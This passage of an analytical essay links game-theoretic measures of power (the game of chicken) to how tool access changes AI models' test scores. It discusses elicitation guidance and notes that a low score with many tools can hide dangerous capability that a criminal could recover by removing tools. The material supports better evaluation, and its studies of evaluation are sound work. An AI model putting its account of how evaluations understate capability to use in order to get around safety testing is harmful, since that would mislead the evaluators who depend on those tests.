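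Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to several agents in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum. The new version fixes a strategy for every player. A player's POWER is then the best expected reward she could get against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals she might have:

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{R_i}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(a, \text{the others' actions under } \sigma)\big]\Big].$$

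Suppose the driver's only goal is to do well in the race. When the other driver drives on one time in ten, swerving and driving on are both worth −0.1 to her, so her POWER is −0.1. If she loses the option to swerve and his strategy stays the same, her POWER is still −0.1. It rises to 1 only when the calculation uses his new strategy, which is always to swerve.

The multi-agent version can therefore measure her gain, but only after someone has worked out how he will respond. Under this version, the gain comes entirely from his change of strategy, since she would have a POWER of 1 against a driver who always swerves even if she kept her steering wheel. A commenter on the post raised a related objection that the definition creates a new and complex problem of inferring the other players' strategies. Turner wrote in the same discussion that tearing off the steering wheel in chicken gives a driver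 a kind of power, but that it was "out of scope" for the project.

POWER averages over her possible goals, while the payoff table covers only one. Suppose she has to decide whether to throw away the steering wheel before she knows if she will want to win the race or turn into a side road, and the two are equally likely. Turning is worth 1 to her whatever he does, and missing the turn is worth 0 unless they crash. He can't tell which goal she has. If she keeps the wheel, there is an equilibrium in which he still drives on one time in ten, and her POWER is ½ × (−0.1) + ½ × 1 = 0.45. If she throws it away, he swerves, and her POWER is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Throwing the wheel away is therefore slightly better, but it stops being worthwhile once the chance that she will want the side road exceeds about 52%.

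Stavrianos also studied games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium. The sum can be higher when players make mistakes. In a chess match between two beginners, for instance, each could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves. As the players improve, one player's gain in POWER increasingly comes at the others' expense. Chicken only partly fits this pattern, because throwing away the wheel also removes the risk of a crash.

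### The score with every tool and the best score

Tests of AI models usually measure results instead of counting options, but they can run into a similar problem. Let P(S) be a model's score on a test when it has the set of tools S. If the evaluator supplies all the available tools, T, the test reports P(T). What the model is capable of with those tools is closer to the best score it could get with any selection of them:

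$$C(T) = \max_{S \subseteq T} P(S).$$

Adding a tool to T can't lower C(T), since every earlier selection is still available, including no tools at all. It can lower P(T).

In Paturi and colleagues' experiment with one unnecessary tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a P(T) of 23.4% and a C(T) of 99.4%, which was its score without the tool. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.0% to Flash-Lite's 23.4% with the tool, but 94.8% to Flash-Lite's 99.4% without it. Flash-Lite would get a nearly perfect score on a third kind of test, which only checks whether a model leaves an irrelevant tool alone, because it seldom called the tool.

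In the game of chicken, C is 1 whether or not the driver has a steering wheel, because a driver who has one can visibly throw it away. But a model that has a tool and tries to ignore it may do worse than a model that never had it.

The best selection of tools depends on the task. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics. Tools raised Mistral Small's accuracy on molecules from 55% to 94%, because a program could answer every question directly. On financial tables, where the model had to combine values the tools returned, its accuracy fell from 74% to 46%.

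Mistral Small scored 45% on tables when the researchers replaced the tools with ones that returned "no information" for every call. Most of its loss on tables therefore seems to come from using the tool interface, and the real tools did little to make up for it. The interface also limited how much the model could write between calls, which may have cut some of its reasoning short.

Tools also made comparisons between models less stable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski worded each question's instructions in five ways. For a typical pair of models on the molecule questions, the gap in accuracy varied by 17 percentage points between wordings when the models had to call the tools themselves, but by only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's answer. Some models called the tool less often under certain wordings, so their scores fell even though the tool was just as accurate. The researchers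 recommend reporting not only accuracy but also how often each model calls its tools and how much comparisons change with the wording.

### Finding the tools that help

An evaluator can rarely test every selection of tools, because ten tools allow 1,024 selections and 40 allow more than a trillion. It takes less work to judge each tool by what its calls contribute. *Eta Given Delta*, from July 2026, defines the marginal utility of a tool call as the model's chance of solving the task after the call minus its chance just before. It had GPT-5.4 read each run and judge whether each call had made success more likely, rather than measuring these chances directly. A tool counts as useful if most of its calls helped.

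In the study, two models each tried to fix 25 software faults, once with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 150 runs. The full set let them search the software's logs, the developers' chat messages and a tracker of planned work. Every run also included basic tools for reading and editing code.

| Extra tools | GPT-5.3-Codex solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tracker | 8 of 25 (32%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
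| Logs only | 9 of 25 (36%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Each task is worth 4 percentage points, so removing the chat and tracker tools gained one model a single task and the other nothing. Having the logs gained one model three tasks and the other four. Even with both models combined, the difference between succeeding in 18 of 50 attempts and 11 of 50 could easily be chance. The study reports consistent accuracy on a second run of the tasks, but that doesn't show that another 25 tasks would give the same result.

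The evidence that removing the two tools saved effort is stronger. GPT-5.3-Codex made 204 calls to the extra tools when it had all three and 87 when it had only the logs. In an average run, the share of calls that the judge considered useful rose from 36% to 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 37% to 59% for Gemini.

Marginal tool utility has two weaknesses as a guide to which tools to remove. It counts every call equally, so a tool that provides one decisive clue and ten useless replies looks harmful. It also assigns no harm to a tool that the model never calls, so it would miss most of Flash-Lite's loss. Finding that loss requires rerunning the test without the tool.

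Trying many selections of tools creates another problem, called the optimizer's curse. The highest score is likely to be partly luck, so it tends to overstate how well the model does with that selection. Three tools allow eight selections, counting the one with no tools. Suppose the model truly solves 36% of such tasks with any of them. If each selection were tested on 25 tasks and the results varied independently, the highest of the eight scores would average about 50%. An evaluator who reported that score as the model's capability would overstate it by about 14 points.

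### What evaluation guidance recommends

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's best performance. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without elicitation, evaluators may greatly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do with a model. It cites research finding that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power.

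The institute's examples of elicitation techniques all add something, such as better prompts, several attempts, or access to a command line or the internet. Its checklist covers the "appropriate use of external tools", which an evaluator could reasonably take to include removing a tool that hinders the agent.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also addresses the danger of overstating capability. It recommends that evaluators adjust their methods on one set of questions and report results from another, with a suggested starting split of 70% to 80% for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also recommends recording which settings they tried and discarded. To apply this to tools, evaluators would choose the selection of tools using the first set and measure performance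 on the second, which removes the inflated score. With 25 tasks, though, only five to eight would be left for the final measurement.

The network's document is mainly about tests in which a model answers questions. It does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of the same practices apply. For agents, it refers evaluators to several other sources, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST. NIST announced that draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for public comments.

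The network also recommends switching off internet access when a test doesn't need it, because models sometimes look up the answers. This may lower the score, but it makes the score a better measure of the ability the evaluator wants to test.

### Consequences for safety

A model that scores poorly with a long list of tools may do better with a shorter one, so the low score doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 tools, sees it fail to carry out a cyberattack, and concludes that it is safe to release. A criminal who gets the model can delete 35 of the tools and try again, and has a strong incentive to look for the selection that works best. An evaluator can reduce this risk by also testing the model with no tools and with only the few that the task seems to need.

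Even C(T) is only a lower limit on what the criminal could achieve, since they could also change the instructions or add tools that the evaluator didn't consider. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, a short instruction recovered most of the lost answers without removing any options.

P(T) is still the right figure for a company that will give its agent exactly those tools, because it predicts the results the company will get. The network's guidance similarly distinguishes measuring typical performance from finding out what a model can do at its best.

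Removing tools for safety can also make an agent better at whatever it can still do, including things its principal wants to prevent. Taking away an agent's email tool stops it from emailing fraudulent messages. But if the tool had been distracting it, the agent may now write more convincing messages for a person to send. The recipients, who had no say in which tools the agent got, are then at risk.

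The restricted agent's best score can't exceed C(T), because every selection from its remaining tools is also a selection from the full list. A developer with a good estimate of C(T) for a dangerous task therefore already has an upper limit for every shorter list, provided the instructions stay the same. A developer who has measured only P(T) needs to test the agent again after removing tools. If Flash-Lite's general-knowledge answers had been dangerous, a test with the tool would have missed most of them, and removing the tool as a precaution would have restored nearly all of them.
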